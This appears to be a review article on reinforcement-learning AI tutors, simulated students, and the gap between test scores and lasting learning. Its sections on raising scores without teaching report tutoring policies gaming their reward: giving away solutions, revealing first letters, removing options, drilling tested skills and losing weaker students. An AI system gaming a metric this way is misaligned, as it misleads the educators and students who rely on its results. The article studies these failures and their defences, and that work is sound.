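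The researchers knew from studies of human learners that telling is bad teaching, so they added a rule against it. They had little choice, because a language model can reuse a copied method about as well as one it worked out, so a reward based on its answers can't reflect how the two differ for people. The new test did make the rule easier to enforce. In TutorRL, the penalty has to outweigh a real increase in the reward from telling. In EDUARDO, telling hardly increases the reward, and the same penalty of 0.2 worked for every size of tutor.

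Training still did not reliably stop tutors from handing over the solution. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, though its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The 14-billion-parameter tutor did so in 32% of conversations, down from 98%.

The comparison of versions also used only one training run for each, with one size of tutor. The margins of error account for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs, which TutorRL's uneven results suggest can be considerable. A jump from 31% to 61% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table could be. Macina and colleagues also say that the experiment can't establish that each part is necessary.

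### Which teaching moves grew

Macina and colleagues also looked at how training had changed the largest tutor's teaching. They ran the tutor and its untrained version through 100 simulated continuations of real tutoring sessions, and used a language model to sort every message into one of 13 types.

| Type of message | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
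| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one session the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untrained tutor explained that Katie's was, because each term was 2 more than the last, and told the student to tick the right box. The trained tutor asked the student for the key difference between the two sequences, and the student gave the explanation.

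The fall in explaining and supplying answers is expected, since the gates penalise both. The tutor also asks for justification more often, although the reward doesn't score these requests directly. It favours them indirectly, because a student who explains her reasoning leaves herself better notes for the test. But the tutor was also told during training that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, so some of the increase may come from the tutor learning to follow its instructions more reliably.

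The tutor stopped assigning independent work. A good tutor gradually withdraws help, so that by the fifth problem the student is working alone. This takes extra time at first and helps the student later, but EDUARDO's lessons end after one problem, so training didn't reward the later benefit. A bandit has the same weakness, but its horizon is a single hint instead of a whole conversation. Lessons with several problems might fix this, but they would require longer simulations and make credit assignment harder.

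Training also may not have been needed to get this style of teaching. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the benchmark's marking criteria as instructions, it matched the trained tutor on supporting the student (both 0.98) and beat it on pressing for rigorous reasoning (0.92 against 0.67) and on avoiding too much help (0.97 against 0.86). When neither had the criteria, the trained tutor did better than Opus on two of the three measures. The trained tutor is also cheaper to run, because it is far smaller and thinks for much less time before replying.

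### How much the simulated student resembles a real one

All of these methods depend on the simulated student behaving enough like a real one for the tutor's training to carry over. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares simulated replies with what real middle-school students wrote at the same point in online maths tutoring. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 instructed to act like a student made the same mistake only 2% of the time. It also gave too many right answers and too few idle remarks. Models trained on real dialogues were better at matching the kind of reply, but still made the same mistake less than a tenth of the time. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every mistake. But if the simulated mistakes differ from the ones students really make, the tutor gets little practice at diagnosing the real ones.

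EDUARDO doesn't tell its student model to act confused, so when the model gets a problem wrong, it really can't solve it. But its mistakes are still those of a language model. A tutor might also become good at teaching Llama 3.1 8B in particular. Macina and colleagues partly address this by testing their tutors with a different student model, which shows that the teaching style carries over to another model.

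Another response, described in *StudentSim*, is to train the simulator on real students' records. One student rarely leaves enough data, so the method first trains a model on many students and then adjusts a copy to each individual. The researchers built 60 of these individual simulators, for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given a description of the player and their recent games. In maths, where the simulators predicted which of four answers a student chose, the advantage was much smaller (64% against 61%).

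The researchers also measured whether the simulators respond to teaching. After a wrong answer and an explanation, the simulated maths students switched to the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. But the measure counted any switch to the right answer as a success, whether or not the real student would have reached it, so a simulator that understood every explanation would get full marks. A simulated student used to train a tutor should fail to understand bad explanations, and this measure gives no credit for that.

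As a trial, the researchers used the simulator to train a chess tutor, with a chess engine measuring how much the simulated player's move improved. Eight chess players rated messages from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had written them. They found 90.5% of the StudentSim tutor's messages free of misleading errors, against 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for one without this training. They also rated its guidance slightly higher and its personalisation much higher. However, the StudentSim reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one penalising false descriptions of the board and one rewarding the intended teaching style. These could easily account for most of the gain in accuracy and personalisation. No learner took lessons from the tutor, and the simulators do not model how people learn and forget over many lessons.

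### What happens with real learners

Studies across the field often lack human tests. Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies of language-model tutors by the strongest claim each could support about learners.

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component works or produces suitable responses | 12 |
| The teaching looks good to human or automatic judges | 49 |
| Better results on a task or during the conversation | 17 |
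| Measured learning in people | 9 |
| Transfer to new material or retention after a delay | 1 |

Many of the 88 studies did not set out to measure learning, so it may be fairer to count only the 62 with an explicit teaching policy. Ten of those measured learning in people, including the one that tested transfer or retention. There is no such measurement for Scarlatos's tutor, TutorRL or EDUARDO.

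Most of the evidence for these tutors is therefore that their teaching looks good, and there is now some reason to doubt that this predicts how much students learn. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people spent an hour either preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, or watching unrelated videos. Those preparing had either a human tutor or one of 13 general-purpose AI tutors with short instructions. Students with AI tutors gained 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and their gains were within about 2 points of those of students with human tutors. Some models that were rated poorly for teaching quality still matched the human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped by getting students to practice more. An hour of practice problems without a tutor might also have produced much of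 the gain, but no group tried that. The final test came straight after the lesson, so any benefit of good explanations over quick answers had little time to appear.

The best classroom evidence on a specialised tutor concerns LearnLM, which Google trained on synthetic and human examples of tutoring and built around teaching quality instead of a student's score. A 2025 version did poorly on TutorRL's measure, raising the simulated student's success by only 4.3 points, less than half as much as TutorRL's model did before training. It gave away the solution in under 1% of conversations and had the highest rating for teaching of any model tested, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggested that it withheld too much.

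*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which real students did fairly well with LearnLM. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a maths unit wrong, the pupil got either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In about half the chats, chosen at random, LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts, changing at most two characters.

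| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next unit has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. The advantage over written hints is much more certain. Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the question they had just discussed but by only 4.5 points on the next topic, which suggests how much a reward like TutorRL's can overstate learning. The hint results also provide a rough check on StudentSim. Only 65% of these pupils corrected their answer after reading a hint, compared with 92% of StudentSim's simulated maths students after an explanation. The questions and explanations were different, but real pupils may well be harder to teach.

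The trial tested LearnLM together with a qualified teacher, so it can't show how LearnLM would do alone. It also can't show lasting effects, because the same pupil could get LearnLM for one question and a human for the next, and the last measure was the next unit in the sequence. The teachers' most common reason for an edit, at 44%, was pace. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and the teachers stepped in before the pupils lost patience. EDUARDO's training, which used a simulated student that never loses patience, more than doubled how often its tutor asks for justification.

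## Raising the score without teaching

Test scores can rise without students learning more. A tutoring system can cause this by making questions easier, teaching only what the test covers, or losing the students who would have done badly. Students can click until the answer appears, schools can drill for the test, and some teachers falsify the results. A training algorithm receives only the score, so it will favour whatever raises it.

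### The first letter of the answer

CK-12's bandit couldn't write out an answer as a language model can, but two of the actions experts prepared for it make a question easier without explaining anything. One removes a wrong option, and the other shows the first letter of the answer. Schmucker and colleagues counted how often the learned policy chose each kind of help for the biology questions.

| Type of question | Lesson paragraph | Hint | Wrong option removed | First letter |
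|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 51.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | – |
| Select all that apply | 43.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% | – |
| Fill in the blank | 57.9% | 6.6% | – | 31.7% |
| Short answer | 55.1% | 5.6% | – | 32.6% |

In one of CK-12's short-answer questions, students must name the type of wave whose particles vibrate parallel to its direction of travel. A student who can't remember whether that is a longitudinal or a transverse wave would need only the letter L as a hint to answer correctly.

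Removing a wrong option raises the expected score of even a student who knows nothing. If she has already picked one wrong option out of four, she has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing right on the second attempt. If the tutor removes another wrong option, her chance rises to 1 in 2. This increase of 17 percentage points is nearly three times the average effect of CK-12's help in biology.

The reward also gave a weight of 0.6 to the student's final ability, but this isn't enough to rule out help that teaches nothing. For students who are guessing, removing an option adds 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07 to the reward, even if it has no effect on ability. The average piece of help adds 0.4 × 0.061 + 0.6 × 0.030 = 0.04. On many questions, the algorithm trained on second attempts alone, so later performance had no influence on the choice of help.

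Calling this gaming would still be too harsh, because the designers put these actions on the list and wanted students to solve the current question partly to keep them engaged. A first letter can also help a student recall a word she half remembers, which is a kind of practice. In the live trial, students' ability also rose, and a shortcut can't raise ability directly. But that gain is an average over all kinds of help, and the paragraphs may have produced all of it.

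CK-12's existing records are probably enough to settle the question. Students received randomly chosen help, so researchers could compare first letters with paragraphs across all the questions that offered both. Detecting a difference of 0.03 in ability, the average effect of help, would take about 63,000 records for each kind of help. At roughly 420 records per action, that would require about 150 questions.

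### Drilling what the test covers

Suppose a course has 100 skills and the test covers 20 of them. A student knows half of the skills, including half of those on the test, and the tutor has time to teach her ten more. She will know 60 skills either way, but she will score 60% if the tutor spreads the ten evenly over the course and 100% if it teaches only the tested skills she is missing. A policy rewarded for the test score will learn to teach only the tested skills if the test always covers the same 20.

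The linear algebra scheduler shows how hard this is to notice. It learned to assign far fewer activities without reducing the gains on its six-question test. It may have cut only wasted time, or it may also have cut material that the six questions didn't cover. The measured gains would look the same.

### Losing the weaker students

A policy can also raise the average by changing who takes the test. Imagine a course with 60 stronger students, who each gain 4 points, and 40 weaker students, who each gain 1. A new policy starts with much harder problems, and 30 of the weaker students quit before learning anything. Everyone else learns exactly as much as before.

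| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger students who finish | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker students who finish | 40 | 10 |
| Average gain of those who finish | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Average gain of all 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

An algorithm trained only on post-tests would select the new policy, although no student learned more and 30 learned less. The students whose departure would raise the score differ by measure. Where beginners gain the most, as in the volume study, the average gain would rise if the children who started near full marks left.

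Researchers can create the same problem when they clean their data. Schmucker and colleagues left out practice sessions with fewer than five questions, to avoid data from students who dropped out early. If a confusing hint on the third question made students give up, this filter would remove their sessions and the hint would look better than it was. The live trial is reassuring here, since students completed more sessions with the learned policy in every course.

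Dropout also makes experimental results harder to trust. Zhou and colleagues' analysis of their hierarchical policy left out 52 of the 180 students. The policy led by about 6.5 points. If each version of the tutor lost the same share of students, the missing students taught with that policy would have had to score about 16 points lower on average than the other missing students to cancel the lead. That seems unlikely, but a much smaller difference could have canceled a lead of one or two points.

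### Students who game the tutor

Students often care more about finishing an assignment than about learning from it. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied what they call *gaming the system*, or getting right answers by exploiting the software's feedback or help. A student might quickly ask for hint after hint until the tutor reveals the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until it accepts one.

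The researchers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 while they learned to draw scatterplots with a maths tutor. They observed one student at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of an eye so that the student wouldn't notice. Students spent 3% of the time gaming, but 24% of them did it at least once. Those who gamed more had lower post-test scores (a correlation of −0.38), and the link remained after the researchers allowed for pre-test scores and general achievement. Students spent 11% of the time chatting about other things, which had a weaker, non-significant link with scores.

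The eight students who gamed most averaged only 8% on the pre-test, so gaming may be a symptom of knowing little to begin with. But 24 students who started just as low and never gamed reached 68% on the post-test, compared with 44% for the eight. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* notes that gaming is linked more strongly to frustration than to general disengagement, so struggling with the lesson may cause some of the gaming.

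Across the systems reviewed in *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, between 10% and 40% of students gamed at least some of the time. For a bandit, the mildest result is noise. If a share *g* of students ignore every hint, the measured difference between two hints shrinks by a factor of 1 − *g*, and the number of students needed to detect it grows by a factor of

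1 / (1 − g)²

That is 1.2 times as many students if 10% ignore the hints and 2.8 times as many if 40% do.

Gaming can also lead the bandit to the wrong choice. Suppose 70% of students read the help. Of these, 72% get a multiple-choice question right after an explanation, compared with 70% after the tutor removes an option. The other 30% of students guess, and they are right 33% of the time after the explanation and 50% of the time with one fewer option. Overall, the explanation succeeds 60% of the time and removing an option 64%, so the bandit will remove an option for everyone, including the majority who would have done better with the explanation.

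This could get worse over time. If CK-12 students learn that the help after a wrong answer is often the first letter of the correct answer, they have a reason to type anything and wait for it. Schmucker and colleagues assume in their model that an action's effect doesn't change over time. Data from students who got help at random, and saw first letters less often, can't show what happens once students expect them.

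Researchers have trained programs to detect gaming from the tutor's logs. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* describes two obstacles. New groups of students may invent their own tricks, and the same trick can look different in another lesson's logs. Even a working detector would need careful use. If a long, confusing hint drives students to guess, deleting every session with guessing would hide the harm the hint does, just as deleting short sessions can.

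### Teaching to the test

Schools have a much longer record of raising scores under pressure than tutoring software does. Researchers look for inflated scores by comparing results on a test that has consequences for schools with results on one that doesn't. In the United States, the usual comparison is with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students in each state.

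In one of the clearest cases, described by testing researcher Daniel Koretz in Education Week (2008), Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national NAEP test. In Texas in the 1990s, minority students made large gains on the state test and much smaller ones on NAEP. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests.

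In another piece for Education Week (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll. Both use a small sample to estimate something much larger. The sample works well until people have a reason to concentrate on it, and then the score no longer represents what the test left out. This can happen even if every question is about something worth learning. Kentucky's teachers seem to have been aware of the problem. Those surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

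The gap has continued, though it is modest. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by 0.046 standard deviations on average, while NAEP scores fell by 0.005. Over ten years, a gap of that size would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. But reardon and colleagues point out that part of the extra state gain may be real learning that NAEP doesn't measure, rather than inflation, because state tests may match what schools teach more closely.

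*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that deliberate cheating by educators, rather than high stakes, causes score inflation, and that the case against high stakes rests largely on one old study of an unnamed school district. The comparisons with NAEP now cover far more than one district, but they can't separate cheating from drilling, since both would raise only state test scores.

### Changing the answers

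Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how many teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated outright, for example by changing students' answers. They had every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's standardised test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and then hardly rose or fell the next, and where the answers showed odd patterns, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of questions.

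Either sign can appear by chance. In the simplest version of their method, *N* is the number of classrooms, *S* the share with a jump among those with ordinary answers, and *A* the share with odd answers among those without a jump. If *B* classrooms show both signs, the number that cheated is at least

B − N × S × A

If each sign appears in 5% of 1,000 classrooms, about 2.5 classrooms would show both by chance. If 40 show both, at least 37 probably cheated.

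Jacob and Levitt found serious cheating in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and held back pupils in some grades who scored below a cut-off. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or stronger ones, where the cut-offs mattered less.

The school system then invited them to help choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the 2002 test, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of it. Pupils typically gain about 15 points on this test in a year. The table shows how reading scores changed from the original test to the retest.

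| Classrooms | Change on retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation of cheating | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | −2.3 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | Slight rise |

The most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress, and their remaining gains were about average for the city. The last row is just as relevant to judging a tutor. Those classrooms had also made unusually large gains but kept them, so a large gain isn't in itself a sign of cheating.

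Even this retest could miss some kinds of inflation. It was another version of the same test, so a class that had spent the year practising that style of question would have done well on both.

### What the defences cost and miss

The simplest defence is **new questions** for every test. They stop students and tutors from memorising answers, but someone has to write them and make sure they are as hard as the old ones. If a new post-test is half a question easier, every student appears to gain half a question. This error doesn't matter much in a randomised trial, because both groups take the same test, but it matters a lot when a school compares one year with the next. In the technical reports on state tests, reardon and colleagues couldn't find estimates of it. If only the numbers change, new questions also fail to catch a tutor that drills a method.

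**Transfer problems** require the same idea in an unfamiliar form, so they are much harder to drill for. But teaching often has a smaller effect on them. If a policy's effect is half as large on transfer problems as on familiar ones, and scores vary equally on both, an experiment needs four times as many students to detect it as reliably. A disappointing result may also mean only that the new problems depend on something the course never taught. And if the reward keeps using the same transfer problem, the tutor can eventually drill students on that too.

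**Counting dropouts** means giving every student who starts a result, even if she never takes the test. A designer can count quitters as having gained nothing or subtract a penalty, as in the volume tutor. But a large penalty can outweigh test gains in the reward. With the volume tutor's penalty of 8 points, a policy that reduces quitting by five percentage points raises its average reward by 0.4 points, as much as the difference in test gains between children with and without the guide. A policy could do this by making the sessions pleasant without teaching anything. The penalty also misses children who stay but stop trying.

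Researchers can sometimes use another test to fill in missing results. After Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, researchers examined whether the scores had risen because some pupils were excluded from the test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that one of them compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. This method works only if there is some other record of what the missing students know.

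**Penalties for giving away answers** act on the tutor directly. Language-model tutors need a judge to decide what counts as giving away an answer, as with EDUARDO's gates, and the judge makes mistakes. A penalty that is too strict can also leave a struggling student with no useful help. Adak and colleagues add that a tutor's compliance with a limit on help isn't evidence that the limit benefits the student.

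For multiple-choice questions, a designer can do without a judge by correcting for guessing:

(success rate − chance of guessing right) / (1 − chance of guessing right)

If 60% of students succeed after an explanation, with three options left, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40. If 65% succeed after the tutor removes another option, the corrected score is (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30, so the explanation now scores higher. The correction takes almost no work, but it can't be used when the tutor gives the first letter of a word, because nobody knows how often a student could guess the word from that letter.

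The most general defence is an **audit test** that the algorithm never trains on, as NAEP is for state tests. It can reveal inflation that nobody thought to look for, but it takes up students' time and requires many students. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two policies takes about 1,570 students per policy. Even though NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject, Reardon and colleagues estimate that less than half of the variation in two-year changes in its scores reflects real differences between states. In Chicago, about 200 classrooms were probably cheating, but the budget allowed for at most 120 retests a year.

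An audit also becomes less reliable if designers keep using it to choose between policies. Suppose they try 20 policies that teach no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The designers then need a new audit to find out whether a policy that passed really teaches better.

An audit costs less if its questions are hidden in the ordinary test. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes research on "self-monitoring assessments", which mix audit questions with the usual ones and can show which schools have inflated scores. A tutoring system could similarly give each student two or three questions from a large reserve that don't count toward the reward. If scores on the rewarded questions rise much faster than scores on the reserve, the policy is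 probably teaching the test. The reserve has to stay secret, though, and each student answers so few of its questions that the comparison works only for large groups.

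## Practice success, test scores and lasting knowledge

Reserve questions can show whether students learned more than the rewarded test covers, but not whether they will still know it a month later. Students may forget most of a course even if the tutor covers all of it and gives away no answers. Another way of teaching may produce worse results at first but leave students knowing more later.

Psychologists therefore distinguish *performance*, what a student can do during or just after practice, from *learning*, the change that lasts. A tutoring system can measure success during practice, often with help available, or on a test without help soon afterwards. It can also use a delayed test or transfer problems. Most of the rewards described so far come from practice or from a test on the same day.

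### Rereading against recall

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they remembered of the other, with no feedback. Everyone took a final recall test after a delay that varied between groups.

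| Delay before the final test | After rereading | After a practice test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A bandit rewarded for the five-minute score would choose rereading, and one rewarded for either later score would choose the practice test. If the gap between the methods changes linearly with the logarithm of the delay, they produce equal scores after roughly half an hour. A post-test at the end of an ordinary lesson could easily come before that, when rereading would still produce the higher score.

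In a second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on one passage. Some read it in all four, some read it in three and then took a test, and some read it in one and took three tests.

| | Four reading periods | Three reading, one test | One reading, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times through the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Recall after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Recall after 1 week | 40% | 56% | 61% |
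| Predicted memory in a week (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The students who only read were the most confident that they would remember the material a week later, but they remembered the least. Student ratings would therefore have favoured reading only, as the five-minute test did. The difference between the students who took one test and those who took three could be due to chance, but both groups clearly remembered more than the students who only read.

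*Why tests appear to prevent forgetting* (Kornell, Bjork and Garcia, 2011) proposes that recalling an idea strengthens the memory of it a lot, while rereading a passage strengthens the memory of every idea a little. Students in the first experiment recalled about 21 of a passage's 30 ideas on the practice test. Rereading would be ahead five minutes later because it makes some of the other nine ideas possible to recall. After a week, many of the slightly strengthened memories would have faded too far to retrieve, but most of the 21 strong ones would remain. On this account, the practice test makes some memories stronger at the start and does nothing for the rest, rather than slowing forgetting itself.

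### Mixed problems, and difficulties that don't help

Mixing different kinds of maths problems can also lower scores during practice but raise them later. In *blocked* practice, a student does all the problems of one kind before starting the next, while *interleaved* practice mixes the kinds. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning*, taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. During practice, students with blocked problems got 89% right and those with mixed problems got 60%. A week later, the blocked group got 20% right and the mixed group got 63%.

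In blocked practice, a student who gets ten wedge problems in a row never has to work out which formula applies, but on a mixed test she has to do it every time. Interleaved practice, which mixes problem types, also helps in schools. In a 2020 trial with 54 seventh-grade classes, Rohrer and three colleagues gave an unannounced test a month after the last practice. Students who had done interleaved worksheets averaged 61%, and those who had done mostly blocked ones averaged 38%. A tutoring system rewarded when the student's next answer is right would learn to assign blocked practice.

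The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles of this kind *desirable difficulties*. Many difficulties don't help people learn, though. Rowland's 2014 review of experiments comparing practice tests with restudy found practically no benefit from testing when people recalled half the material or less and got no feedback. That fits the explanation above, since a failed attempt to recall something doesn't strengthen the memory of it. Brunmair and Richter's 2019 review of interleaving experiments found a moderate benefit for maths problems and a larger one for telling painters' styles apart, but blocking worked better for lists of words. Hard-to-read fonts seemed to improve memory in early experiments, but most later ones failed to repeat the result.

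Practice tests can also take time away from study. Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, found that people who alternated between studying a word list and being tested on it remembered more after a week than people who were mostly tested. So a designer can't simply reward the tutor for making practice harder. The right amount of difficulty depends on the material, the feedback and how often the student succeeds, and the designer has to test students later to find it.

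### Help that is gone by the exam

Help from a language model can produce a similar reversal within a single lesson. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice some students had only their books and notes, some had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and some had a version called GPT Tutor, which was told to give hints and not answers.

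| | Practice grade, compared with no AI | Exam grade, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes, so a 17% reduction would turn a grade of 30 into about 25. Students with the ordinary version often used it as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and then did worse without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students who had AI help also overestimated how much they had learned.

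GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades without a clear effect on the exam, so an algorithm rewarded for practice grades would have strongly favored it. Some of its lead in practice over ordinary GPT-4, which often made mistakes, probably came from accuracy, because GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment measured dependence on help but didn't measure forgetting.

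*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports what looks like a similar harm over a whole term. The trial, at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, involved 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added a GPT-4o assistant to their course pages. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Practice scores had risen first in Turkey, but here the estimated effects on homework were zero or negative. Participation in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes fell most, by 0.90 standard deviations.

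In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education researcher Brendan Bartanen doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss fell on the users, each would have lost about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations, an implausible drop that would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Access might have changed how non-users behaved, for example by suggesting that AI of any kind was welcome in the course. Each group had only 15 instructors, so chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. Missed quizzes and assignments can also lower a course grade directly, even if a student knows as much as before.

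The assistant also did little tutoring. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer, and nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result from a trial with 7,200 students in 55 science and maths classes, where instructors designed AI tools for their own students. The two trials differ in too many ways to show that the tools' design caused the difference in results. Still, Liu's result is weak evidence about tutoring and a poor comparison for the Turkish experiment.

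### Choosing when to allow AI

If constant help does harm, a policy could be trained to choose when to offer it. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, used reinforcement learning to decide when students could open an ordinary AI chatbot. The students read three texts about social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. The policy used failed attempts, time spent and earlier AI use to decide when to unlock the chatbot, which then stayed available for the rest of that text.

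The researchers trained the policy on simulated students, with settings based on a pilot study of nine people. Its reward favoured finishing, finishing quickly, alternating between tasks with and without AI, and getting access to AI after a struggle. It penalised early access and didn't include a test score. In effect, the researchers based the reward on what theories of learning recommend and let the algorithm work out the timing.

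After a group drawing activity to distract them, 105 students answered new questions without AI.

| | Constant access | Timed access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the chatbot | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Unaided score, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |

Students with timed access to the chatbot had final scores 0.59 standard deviations higher than students with constant access. They did no better than students without AI, though that comparison is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 points worse to 0.8 points better. Since 43% of the students with timed access never used the chatbot, much of the advantage over constant access may come from keeping the chatbot unavailable. Mistakes during practice didn't differ significantly between timed and constant access, so a reward based on them could have failed to reflect the difference in final scores.

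Even the advantage over constant access is less certain than it looks. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between sessions, the result would no longer be statistically significant. The policy also gave students a reason to unlock the chatbot by answering wrongly on purpose, and one student admitted being tempted to.

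Delaying access doesn't always help, either. In an experiment where students spent 25 minutes with an economics textbook, those with an AI tutor did better on a test taken afterwards without it. Most of the benefit came from students who had the tutor throughout, not from those who had to wait ten minutes. Both experiments tested students in the same sitting, so neither shows which kind of access leaves students knowing more a week later.

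### Three in a row, then a test a week later

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested students a week after they practiced. More than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used a maths practice program called NUMI for one class period. The software randomly assigned each student to one of two topics, to practice with or without an AI tutor, and to one of two rules for moving on. Under the mastery rule, students had to get three questions in a row right. The others could move on after trying one question.

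The mastery rule worked well by every measure taken during practice. In the first exercise, students attempted 4.6 more questions, got 1.2 more right, and were 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row. A week later, the rule on its own had produced no clear improvement.

Luck may explain part of this. A student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right somewhere in the first ten. Other students may have understood the method in class and forgotten it over the week. Oreopoulos and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but under both, a streak was a poor measure of lasting knowledge.

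The AI tutor almost reversed the pattern. Students with it worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, which would lower its score under many reward formulas. Under the mastery rule, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next right answer. A week later, they got the question on the first exercise right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for students without the tutor. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught something specific.

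The three-point difference is not much smaller than the effect of practice itself. Among students with neither the tutor nor the mastery rule, those who had practised the first exercise scored 4.3 points higher on it than those who had practised the other topic. The delayed test had only four questions, which makes modest effects hard to detect even with thousands of students.

### Professors who raise this term's grades

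Human teachers can also do well on an early measure at the expense of a later one. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy is an unusually good place for such a study because it assigns students to professors at random, gives the same exams in all sections of a required course, and requires everyone to take a common set of later courses, so students can't avoid the subjects they learned badly.

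Professors whose students got higher grades than expected in introductory calculus tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later courses that built on calculus. Less experienced professors tended to raise grades in the introductory course, while more experienced and better qualified ones tended to raise grades in the later courses. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors kept closer to the material on the exam, while the others taught for a deeper understanding that didn't earn marks on the exam. Another possibility is that students who found the first course hard learned to study harder.

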